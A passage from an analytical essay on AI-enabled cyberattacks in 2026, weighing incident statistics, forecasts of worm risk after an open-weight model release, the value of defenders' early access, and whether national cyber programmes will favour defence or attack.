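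Defenders were strained, whatever the cause. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims after a break-in, reached full capacity on 29 October, and other firms also turned victims away, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). When responders are scarce, customers who can't pay much are likely to wait longest. This shortage occurred without a worm, which is a bad sign for the scenario in which 250,000 companies need help at once.

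*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The true increase may be smaller, because the database counts published reports and journalists and security companies were looking much harder for AI in 2026. Only 57 of the 289 incidents recorded since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases (16%) in 2025 and 79 of the 177 (45%) in 2026, a rise that is harder to explain by publicity alone.

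### Would a free Mythos have been survivable?

In April 2026 many people thought that a public release of Mythos Preview would be a disaster. In early October Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that events had refuted them, because the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month and little seemed to have changed. Lambert wrote that the people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction and would probably be proved wrong. But Lambert had acknowledged earlier, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that this case was less clear-cut than previous scares about open models.

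By the end of the month Lambert had second thoughts about the word "fine". Lambert wrote that it suited people who already expected a difficult period but understated the expense and disruption facing the software industry. Lambert also conceded that some AI safety researchers had reasonably described the risk as a period of instability, but kept the main claim that the trouble would look like an acceleration and that people are good at muddling through.

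Critics can reply that harm takes time to appear after a model is released. WannaCry appeared within four weeks of the EternalBlue leak, but its creators had a finished exploit, while someone who downloads a model still has to build one. Many people at the conference Mowshowitz describes predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to twelve months, and that period has barely begun.

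The spread of Artex suggests that attackers are still adopting AI tools. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 control panels for the tool exposed on the internet. About 90% of them first appeared after GitHub had removed the software. Testers and curious people may run many of these panels, and the count doesn't measure how many attacks they launched. But the tool's removal from GitHub evidently did not stop people from using it.

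Saxe would answer that models able to write convincing scam messages have been available for years without transforming crime. That is a fair point about fraud, but it applies less well to exploits, because the best scammers could already write a convincing email, while most hackers could not get the best exploits.

The quiet months since GLM-5.3's release in late August are very weak evidence about the risk of worms. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median superforecaster put the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm at about 5% without the imagined uplift and 15% with it. At those rates, the chance of three months without such a worm is 98.7% in the first case and 96.0% in the second. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 49%. With the median expert's figures, 12% and 41%, that probability would be about 47.5%.

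So Lambert can't claim that the absence of a catastrophe since August refutes the warnings. That would take years without one. Smaller attacks are frequent enough that they can test the warnings sooner, and the autumn's evidence on them fits Lambert's own description of an acceleration. It also fits Epoch AI's June forecast that wide access would cause a big increase in successful attacks unless people installed fixes much faster. Much of the evidence about October isn't about GLM-5.3, because the researchers who found the PHP flaws used a closed American model.

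### Does a head start work?

Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. They used the time to find thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. This must have prevented some attacks, though nobody can count them.

The head start left a great deal undone, as some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents had expected. Ten-year-old flaws in PHP, some of the most widely used software in the world, survived until October, six months after Glasswing began. Mozilla was a partner, yet GLM-5.3 still found a zero-day in Firefox that autumn. (If Mozilla's programmers had introduced the flaw recently, the early search could not have caught it.)

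A head start of a few months is enough for companies like Mozilla and Google, which can send an update to most of their users within days, but much too short for the owner of an unsupported web server. It therefore helps most with software that updates itself. A longer head start would help other systems only if somebody used the time to replace the old machines.

Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before releasing its weights. Two weeks is enough time to test a model's safeguards and perhaps repair a handful of programs, but too short for users worldwide to install the repairs.

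Early access also favours those the developer chooses. A better arrangement might give the makers of widely used software a head start and everyone else broad, monitored access. Saxe recommends something close to this for closed models. A hospital's defenders could then use a strong model while the developer watched for abuse. Hugging Face's experience shows how this could fail: the safeguards would have to tell defenders from attackers when both ask the same questions.

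### Will national programmes defend or attack?

No government publishes how it divides its use of cyber-capable models between defence and attack, and a stated aim such as South Korea's is not enough to predict what an agency will do when its model finds a serious flaw in Windows. Reporting the flaw to Microsoft gets it fixed for everyone, including the country's rivals, but keeping it secret, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue, leaves the country's own citizens exposed.

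AI may make keeping a flaw secret less attractive. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year, an agency that kept a flaw secret for five years had about a 25% chance that somebody else would find it. If many people searching the same code with similar models raised the yearly chance to, say, 50%, the five-year chance would be about 97%. The agency would then have good reason to report the flaw, but also a reason to exploit it soon, before somebody else got it fixed, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

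Outsiders can look for signs that a state's programme is mainly defensive. Such a programme should produce a stream of reports to software makers, many of which the public can eventually see. It should also spend much of its effort on routine work, such as finding forgotten servers, replacing guessable passwords and checking which machines lack updates. The hackers who broke into Taiwanese government accounts in July relied on those weaknesses. Little of this work requires a model that can write a chain of exploits for Chrome, although Cloudflare's experience shows that some skill at exploitation helps defenders decide what to fix first.

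A small state that mostly uses foreign software and has no rival to spy on will probably use a cyber-capable model mainly for defence. One with a hacking unit will be tempted to use it for attack as well, and that unit may get the model first because its staff already know how to use it.
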